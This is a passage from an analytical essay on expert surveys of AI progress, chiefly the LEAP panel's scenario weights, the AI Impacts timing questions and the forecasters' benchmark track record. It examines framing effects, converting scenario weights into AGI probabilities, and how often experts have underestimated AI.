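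Tereick also argued that a large framing effect should make answers to this question inconsistent with the rest of LEAP, where panelists were free to give very low answers. Murphy likewise pointed to the question about AI's impact on society by 2040, in which the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of the field. Experts who expected stagnation would hardly have given that answer, so it is evidence that the three scenarios did not create their optimism. But it doesn't help much in judging the 23%, because someone who expects AI to be the technology of the century by 2040 could give rapid progress by 2030 a probability of 3% or 30%.

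Murphy also warned, fairly, against treating noise as proof that there is no signal. Random noise averages out over hundreds of panelists, but a list they all read can push their answers in the same direction. A larger panel would then make the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

FRI could measure this effect with the control group that Bouchard asked for. A random half of the panel would see the existing list, and the other half would see a list with a fourth option, "little or no progress". The extra option should not change anyone's considered probability of rapid progress, but it lowers the equal share from a third to a quarter. The average for "rapid" should then fall by λ/12, so FRI could estimate λ by multiplying the drop by 12. A drop from 23% to 20.5% would mean a λ of 0.3. Murphy told Bouchard that LEAP already included tests of framing and of how it elicits forecasts,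 that FRI would share more about them, and that ideas for further experiments were welcome.

### What happens when researchers vary the wording

The best evidence on AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. According to its *FAQ*, the project randomly assigns different versions of some questions, so a gap between the answers to two versions can't be due to different kinds of people answering them.

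One version of the question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Researchers forecast full automation of labor much later than high-level machine intelligence, even though an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

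| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The same pattern appeared in the first survey in the series, in 2016. The combined forecast for all tasks was 45 years away, while the median answer for full automation in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was 100 years.

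The 2024 figures come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran that December and published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the dates for both tasks and occupations in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and said the researchers behind the survey were unsure why the gap is so large. The gap is smaller than it used to be, but only because both dates have come closer. Eight years of news about AI have not made the answers to the two questions converge. Measured from the year of each survey, the date for occupations was 3.7 times as far away as the date for tasks in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

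Some of this difference may be reasonable. Murphy thought one could reasonably dispute that automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations, and some respondents may have thought of occupations in which people want a human, such as priest or athlete. The occupations version also followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have led people to think about obstacles that "every task" does not bring to mind. Whatever the reason, anyone who quotes only one of the dates is choosing between two different forecasts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the earlier date, for tasks, has received far more publicity. He recommended merging the two, and his method gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

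AI Impacts also varies how it phrases its questions, which should not affect the answers. It asks half of the researchers for the probability that machines will reach a milestone within a given number of years, and the other half for the number of years until the probability reaches a given level. In 2023, both groups were given the same definition of machines doing all tasks. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Asking for probabilities produces later forecasts throughout these surveys, and LEAP's scenario question also asks for a percentage by a fixed date. If the same pattern holds there, panelists might have sounded more optimistic had FRI asked them when rapid progress would arrive.

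For a forecast about 2030, differences in near-term probabilities are more useful than differences in distant dates. In Adamczewski's tables, the average probability researchers gave for the ten years after the 2023 survey was 18% for all tasks, three times the 6% for all occupations.

The largest wording effect on record comes from FRI's own research. In a 2023 study of existential risk, FRI asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before filling in the blank in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. After learning of this, Bouchard wrote that there should be no more doubt about how much wording can matter.

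Murphy thought she was confusing two problems. The extinction result shows how badly people handle very small probabilities, which is different from being swayed by the phrasing of a question. AI Impacts faced a related worry because its own respondents gave a median of at least 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It argued that someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced AI also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who had not. Four different wordings of the question all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, so changing the wording does not always change the answer. AI Impacts knew of no other study that had found an effect like FRI's, and pointed out that the tiny numbers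 are not necessarily more accurate.

These replies are stronger for the scenario question than for extinction. An average of 23% can't come from people who rounded 0.01% up to 1%. Bringing the panel down to Bouchard's 1 in 10,000 would take a 2,300-fold distortion, and nothing in AI Impacts' timing questions comes near that for ten-year forecasts. A threefold distortion is easy to believe and would put the panel's considered probability at about 8%. After that correction, someone who starts at 10% would be slightly above the panel instead of well below it, but someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 would still be far below it.

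## From a scenario weight to a date for AGI

Even if the panel's probability for the rapid scenario is about 23%, that is not a probability of AGI. To convert one into the other, you need to know which futures count as "rapid", how many of them include AGI as you define it, and what could happen after 2030, when LEAP's scenarios end.

### What "best matching" covers

None of FRI's three scenarios will come true exactly as written. In the rapid scenario that Murphy and colleagues gave the panel, AI makes an album as good as the Grammy Album of the Year, robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers, and AI agents run a publishing company and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives would. If a scenario contains ten independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten come true is only 35%. The rapid scenario contains more than ten, and few people would give most of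 them 90%. But FRI asked only how likely each scenario was to be the best match, so the 23% covers every future in which AI at the end of 2030 resembles the rapid scenario more than the other two.

Every possible state of AI in 2030 counts as whichever of the three scenarios it most resembles, even if the resemblance is weak. The moderate scenario has a limit on each side, but the slow scenario has no lower limit and the rapid scenario has no upper limit. If AI barely improves after 2025, that counts as slow. If AI surpasses people at everything in 2028 and is far beyond them two years later, that counts as rapid. The weights therefore don't show how far the outcome might be from the scenarios described. Murphy said in the Forum discussion that FRI had not designed the question to capture such extreme possibilities, and would not personally use it to form a view of them.

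The borders between the regions are vague. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all jobs of up to 5 days, or 40 working hours. Suppose AI in 2030 reliably handles jobs of up to 20 hours. That is closer to 8 in hours but closer to 40 in ratio, because 20 is half of 40 but two and a half times 8. FRI didn't say which measure to use, and software is only one of many skills in the descriptions. It acknowledged that some capabilities might progress slowly and others fast, and asked panelists to choose the best scenario "in sum". Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about 2030 and still choose different scenarios if one gives the most weight to scientific research and the other to robots.

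People also disagree about how much a description implies. Bouchard, in *A major flaw*, took the slow scenario to be at least nearly AGI, while Murphy and colleagues summarised it as progress that levels off close to where AI already was. Bouchard later suggested that such disagreements may arise because some people take the skills in a scenario to be everything the AI can do, while others take them as examples of thousands more. An AI that can do only the listed tasks is a bundle of useful products, but one that can also do thousands of others like them might well be close to AGI.

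The 23% is a forecast of capabilities, not of mass unemployment or an economic boom. A system that regulators keep off the market would still count toward "rapid". Anyone who thinks of AGI as machines actually doing most of the work also needs to estimate how long adoption would take, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He sees an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. Adding the two medians gives a date of roughly 2044 for this second milestone.

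Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse-gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is, and that people would otherwise make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which have no known frequencies like those used in natural science, and that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge. FRI sides with Schneider. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection applies to AI too, since rapid AI progress has no known frequency either. But 23% can still express how confident the experts are, as long as it refers to a region and the experts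 at least roughly agree on where that region begins.

### The bridge formula

Given weights for the regions, the probability of AGI by a date t is

P(AGI by t) = sum over scenarios of [weight × P(AGI by t, given the scenario)].

This is valid for any list of scenarios that covers every possibility without overlap, as LEAP's list does under the best-match rule. The survey supplies the weights but not the chance of AGI within each scenario, because that chance depends on what the person means by AGI.

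Nadia and Tom are two hypothetical people who both accept LEAP's weights and want a probability of AGI by the end of 2032. Nadia defines AGI as AI that can do most of what an office worker does at a computer, and like Bouchard, she thinks even the slow scenario comes close. Tom defines it as AI that can do every job, including physical ones, and can learn a new job with no more practice than a person needs. The chances in their columns are invented for illustration.

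| Scenario | Weight | Nadia's chance of AGI, given the scenario | Tom's chance of AGI, given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 49% | 90% | 5% |
| Rapid | 23% | 100% | 50% |
| All scenarios together | 100% | 78% | 14% |

Nadia and Tom agree about the survey and could agree about everything that AI will do by 2032, but Nadia's probability of AGI is more than five times Tom's. A threefold distortion of the kind seen in other AI surveys would change Tom's forecast much more than Nadia's. If the weight on "rapid" should have been 8% instead of 23%, with the other 15 points going to "moderate", Nadia's probability would only fall from 78% to 77%, because she expects AGI in almost every moderate world. Tom's would fall by half, to 7%. So a person should work out how much their chance of AGI differs between scenarios before worrying about the exact weights.

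The formula also limits what someone can consistently believe. Bouchard considered the rapid scenario a much higher bar than AGI. If so, every rapid world contains AGI, and anyone who accepts a 23% weight on "rapid" has to give AGI by the end of 2030 at least 23%, whatever they think of the slow and moderate scenarios. Bouchard rejected the weight, so her view was consistent. Someone who accepted it and still put AGI at 1 in 10,000 would have to think that at most 1 in 2,300 rapid worlds contains AGI.

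Anyone who borrows the panel's weights should take each scenario to cover the same range of outcomes as the panel did. Nadia gives AGI a 40% chance in the slow scenario because she reads its description as nearly AGI. If much of the 28% came from panelists who thought AI had already reached that level in 2025, or who expected it to stagnate below that level, 40% is the wrong number to multiply by 28%. Nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the 28% came from such panelists.

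The weights also become less useful for later dates, because each scenario describes the world at the end of 2030. Knowing which scenario came true would rule out a lot for 2032, but for 2050, what happens in the two decades after 2030 could easily matter more. For dates that far away, it is better to ask the experts about AGI directly.

### The panel's own dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about AGI in LEAP's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists,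 and the year they expect that agreement if it happens.

This is also a metaprediction, but it is easier to interpret than the scenario question because FRI asked for the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of a vote. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming a majority does eventually agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance of that happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

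The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each figure by 80% puts the probability of AGI at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches one half in the late 2050s, although 2050 is easy to misquote as the date when experts think it does.

Multiplying two medians like this doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' own probabilities. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 60%, 10% and 25% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2039 are 57%, 8% and 12.5%, so the true median is 12.5%. If the same numbers were paired differently, the true median could be above 20%. FRI could calculate the product for each panelist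 and publish the median of those products. Until it does, 20%, 40% and 60% are approximations.

### How "rapid" by 2030 fits with AGI around 2050

These dates look late for a panel that gave 23% to rapid progress by 2030. The rapid scenario sounds at least as advanced as AGI, and if every version of it included AGI, the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would have to be at least 23%. But if the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is spread evenly over the 13 years after the survey, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 7%. It would be lower still if the chance per year rises at first, as the quartiles suggest.

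The comparison sets an average against a median, and a few very high answers can raise an average. But the median expert gave "rapid" 20%, so the choice of statistic explains only three of the roughly 16 percentage points between the two figures. Correcting for a modest pull toward equal shares (λ = 0.3) would lower the expert median to about 14%, still twice 7%.

The difference between a vote share and a probability could explain the whole gap. An expert who thinks rapid progress is only 7% likely should answer 23% if she expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" when it happens and 18% when it doesn't. The 18% who vote "rapid" wrongly would not affect her answer about AGI, since they are far short of a majority. But for the reasons given earlier, not every panelist can have reasoned this way, so the difference probably explains only part of the gap.

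The definitions differ more than the words "rapid" and "AGI" suggest.

| | Rapid scenario (2025) | AGI in Wave 8 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | Resemble the rapid description more than the other two | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Part of the description | Irrelevant |
| Running cost | No more than a human's pay for the same time | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
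| Availability | A system exists | A system is on sale |
| What panelists forecast | The share of the panel choosing "rapid" | The chance that a majority agrees, and the year |

AGI is easier to reach than the rapid scenario in its requirements for cost and robots, but much harder in another respect, because a single occupation in which AI falls short rules it out. In 2030, AI might far outperform programmers and bookkeepers but still trail the best surveyors and trial lawyers. The panel could then reasonably judge that the rapid scenario had happened but that AGI did not yet exist. Panelists must also expect a majority to agree that AGI exists, which could take years after a system first qualifies.

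Running the bridge formula backwards shows how large a difference the definitions alone would have to explain. If AGI by 2030 is 7% likely and can happen only in a rapid world, then 7/23, or about 30%, of rapid worlds contain AGI. That share would be strangely low if "rapid" meant the literal story, in which AI can compete with the best human minds, but it is reasonable if most rapid worlds are only just closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one. The panel's answers about social impact also suggest that it considers this kind of AGI a very demanding standard. In Wave 8, the average expert gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture. That is higher than the rough 20% for AGI by 2039, although this again compares an average with a median.

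Even the definition of AGI is slightly uncertain. A footnote in FRI's post describes the question as being about the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but covering "the vast majority" of tasks is easier than covering every occupation. The footnote also leaves out cost and the panel's agreement. The longer definition looks like the actual question, so the table uses it.

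The timing of the surveys doesn't explain the gap either. FRI asked the scenario question in the summer of 2025 and the AGI question about nine months later. Experts became more optimistic in between, which would tend to make their AGI dates earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both waves, the experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale of technological impact where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' median for the "rapid" scenario was still 20% in February 2026.

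Forecasts about AI can also go out of date quickly. About six months after Wave 8, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They did so after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. All of them now thought that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their views are much more aggressive than LEAP's and concern AI research, not every occupation, so they don't show what the panel would answer now. Even so, a half-year-old expert forecast may predate evidence that its readers have already seen.

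The 23% and the AGI dates are therefore compatible, mainly because "rapid" covers a wide range of outcomes, the Wave 8 definition of AGI is strict, and some panelists were forecasting votes. Someone with a similar definition should start from the AGI dates and ignore the scenario weights. Someone who applied the bridge formula to the 23% and assumed that rapid progress implies AGI would get a probability for 2030 more than three times as high as the panel's later answers suggest.

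FRI could test this explanation with data it already has, because in Wave 8 it also asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario will arrive. Its post on the wave gives neither the answers nor its definition of "rapid", and refers readers to the LEAP website for further questions. The same people answered this question and the AGI question in the same weeks, so timing would not affect a comparison. If "rapid" means the same as in 2025 and the panel expects it well before AGI, the experts do regard it as a lower bar than AGI. If they expect it at about the same time as AGI or later, the 23% was probably too high as a probability for 2030. The 2050 date for AGI applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the comparison would have to treat both answers the same way.

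### Forecasts within a scenario

Readers who don't trust the weights can still learn from what the experts expect in each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on LEAP's ninth wave, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert answered as follows.

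| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers do not depend on how likely rapid progress is. Mathers, who gave it 2 or 3%, and an AI company leader who gives it 70% could both accept them and apply the bridge formula with their own weights. FRI's post has no figure for the moderate scenario, but that figure presumably lies between those for the other two, so a person can calculate a range for 2100 by setting it first to 2% and then to 10%.

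| Weights (slow / moderate / rapid) | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 78% / 20% / 2% | 2.2% to 3.8% |
| 28% / 49% / 23% | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| 5% / 25% / 70% | 7.6% to 9.6% |

Raising the weight on "rapid" from 2% to 70% multiplies the risk by between two and four and a half. Many decisions about AI safety would be the same at either end of the table, so people who disagree about the speed of AI may have less to argue about than they think. However, the inputs are rough, because they are medians, which don't combine exactly, and because people's answers become unstable when probabilities are as small as 0.08%, as the previous section described.

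The same method works for quantities. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Someone who considers rapid progress practically impossible can ignore the $70 billion and still conclude from the panel's forecasts that losses will probably more than double. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about benefits in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

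None of these differences isolates the effect of speeding AI up or slowing it down. An expert who imagines rapid progress by 2030 may also imagine looser regulation, fiercer competition between companies or higher spending on research, and each could change the number of deaths by itself. If a government slowed AI down by law, the result might differ from the slow world the experts imagined, where progress may have been slow because the technology was hard.

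## How accurate the surveyed experts have been

Even if the panel's percentages mean what they seem to, they are useful only if the panelists know something about the future of AI. LEAP's computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations, and twelve panelists have been among *TIME*'s 100 most influential people in AI. But people can be eminent in a field without being able to predict it, and those who agree to answer a survey may differ from those who decline.

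### Who answered

FRI wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Of the 4,013 candidates on its full list, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Some of the other panelists joined because an invited expert had recommended them. People from the AI industry participated at the lowest rate, 57 out of 1,640.

Murphy and colleagues compared the respondents with the experts they had set out to reach. About 14% of the target group had ties to Effective Altruism, but 28% of the respondents did. FRI defined such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of the respondents. If people with Effective Altruism ties and lab staff both expect faster progress than other experts do, the two imbalances partly cancel out.

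FRI corrected for these imbalances by raking, a standard technique in opinion polling. Raking gives more weight to respondents from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented groups, repeating this for one characteristic after another until the weighted panel resembles the target. In the weighted panel, 12% have Effective Altruism ties and 16% are from top labs. FRI also adjusted for age, gender, continent, education, experience and field. The 23% already includes these weights, which made little difference to LEAP's results. In each of the first three waves, the typical expert median did not move, and the largest change to any median was 0.38 of a standard deviation.

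Reweighting can't correct for differences between experts who match on every trait used to set the weights. Suppose half of the invited experts give rapid progress a 10% chance and the other half give it 30%, for an average of 20%. If the second half are twice as likely to take part, perhaps because they enjoy answering monthly questions about AI more, the respondents' average is about 23%. If both halves also have the same mix of ages, countries and companies, weighting by those traits won't bring the average back to 20%. The bias could also run the other way, since the lab employees who expect the fastest progress may be too busy to take part. At most 27 top-lab employees answered, and after reweighting, each counts as about two people on average.

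A different mix of professions on the panel would have given much the same forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and industry staff, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. However, people in each profession may have volunteered for the same reasons, which could have skewed every group's forecasts in the same direction.

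The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question, including written explanations. Superforecasters took twice as long. The experts' forecasts are thoughtful guesses by knowledgeable people rather than the results of research into each question.

### The 2022 tournament

The longest available record for this kind of panel comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In the tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also spent months trying to persuade each other, with little effect. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions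 were known, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did.

Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The tournament's best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile, so expertise or forecasting skill helped.

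Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend line. This is a good reason to prefer a panel's median to the opinion of any one famous scientist, but a weaker reason to abandon a careful extrapolation of trends.

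On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
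| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A low number in this table isn't a mistake by itself, because good forecasters should sometimes be surprised. But all four surprises were in the same direction. Multiplying the four forecasts gives a chance of about 1 in 500 on the experts' numbers and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', but that assumes the outcomes were independent. They were far from independent, because better language models raised all four results at once. The participants' errors are therefore better described as one large underestimate than as four separate mistakes.

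The experts gave the actual AI outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This may be because they expected faster progress, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on the climate questions, where it made them less accurate. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

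AI experts may have had real insight, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and that optimism happened to be right about AI. The tournament had too few AI questions to tell which. In LEAP, the average superforecaster gave the rapid scenario 14%, compared with the experts' 23%. The tournament is a reason to lean toward the experts' figure, though not a strong one.

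### Early results from LEAP

Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or later, but a few can already be compared with results.

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, many of which take a mathematician hours or days. LEAP's experts forecast the best score on its first three tiers of difficulty in summer 2025, when the figure they saw was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result for the end of 2025 as 40.7%, a gain of almost 22 percentage points rather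 than the 12 the median expert expected.

The result was higher than at least three-quarters of the experts had predicted. But FRI had also asked for a range, and the median expert saw a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%. The result was just below that, inside the range that a typical expert gave a 50% chance of containing it, so the error was moderate.

The forecast for 2030 looks much worse. Epoch AI has since added a fourth tier of problems that take experts weeks or months, and LEAP's question doesn't include it. In September 2026, the technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected, 43-problem version of this tier. A model that solves nearly all of these problems can presumably solve more than 75% of the easier ones in LEAP's question. If so, AI reached the median expert's 2030 level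 more than four years early.

Panelists also explained their forecasts, and some of those explanations now look wrong. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", and panelists with low forecasts commonly thought that the fastest progress was already over. Someone who gives AGI a low probability for either of these reasons should reconsider, regardless of what the surveys show.

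LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard set to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results. It concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

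AI matched a five-year forecast within months, but the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. According to a note under FRI's post, the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The website also changes its problems over time, and later sets may be harder. The 2026 forecast was certainly too low, but this is weak evidence about how far wrong the experts are in general.

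An AI model's time horizon, as measured by METR, is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In 18 days, the best time horizon had risen by 84% of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year. With more than seven months left, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, their forecast will very probably turn out to be too low.

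FRI also asked when AI will forecast better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. In early 2026, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to headlines about these dates. Many respondents who gave early dates had also argued that beating the benchmark would not mean much, because many of its questions are on subjects like weather and finance, where AI benefits from easy access to data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument. It also pointed out that superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions taken from prediction markets, which tend to require more judgment.

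That lead did not last long. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on these market questions, and several systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall. This result is a tie, whereas LEAP asked about a victory, and it relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute planned to renew in autumn 2026. Still, the superforecasters' guess of 2028 now looks better than the experts' guess of 2030, a rare case in which the superforecasters expected faster progress.

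### What benchmark errors imply about AGI

The experts keep underestimating AI, so it is reasonable to adjust their 23% for rapid progress upward. Someone who expected AI to take until 2030 to do what it did in 2026 was wrong about the speed of progress, and the same belief probably affected their answer on the scenarios.

The right size for the adjustment is harder to determine, because people who forecast benchmarks well do not necessarily forecast AGI well. The best evidence comes from a survey run by the website AI Digest at the start of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were about as bullish as any group of forecasters, and half of them expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results at the end of the year.

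| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters did well, and their large errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. So the errors of LEAP's experts were not inevitable. But the survey does not show that the bullish forecasters are also right about 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference was not significant. In FRI's tournament, too, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

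One reason is that two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil's view does not depend on benchmark scores rising slowly, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. RE-Bench shows why someone might think so. Its tasks are neat and self-contained, and the AI can quickly tell whether it is doing better. Researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and have several projects running at once, so a model could get top marks on RE-Bench and still not be able to replace them.

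If benchmarks were the only thing that experts had underestimated, this objection would be stronger. But the AI Digest forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, though, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Customers were paying for AI much faster than even this group had expected, which is hard to explain if it was only getting better at tests. (The group did overestimate how worried Americans would be. It expected 2% to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.)

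Revenue doesn't measure AGI either, since a company can earn billions from a product that writes good code but can't do most other jobs. The benchmark results are most informative about the parts of the rapid scenario that resemble benchmarks, such as software and mathematics. They are weak evidence about whether a robot will be able to fix the plumbing in an unfamiliar house, and the robotics specialists on the panel were among the most doubtful.

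There is also a general reason to expect experts to be worse at predicting when AGI will arrive than at other parts of their work. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and people need long practice with good feedback. Nurses and firefighters often work under both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not.

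Benchmarks come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Scores often follow trends, and a forecaster who is wrong finds out within months. With AGI, the only people who have found out whether their date was right are those whose date passed without it, and AGI will arrive only once. AI researchers get constant feedback on whether their systems work, which makes them good at building AI and probably good at judging which methods are promising, but it doesn't give them practice in predicting when a whole field will reach a distant goal. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a panelist who works from an explicit model may do better, but with eight minutes per question, most panelists probably relied heavily on intuition.

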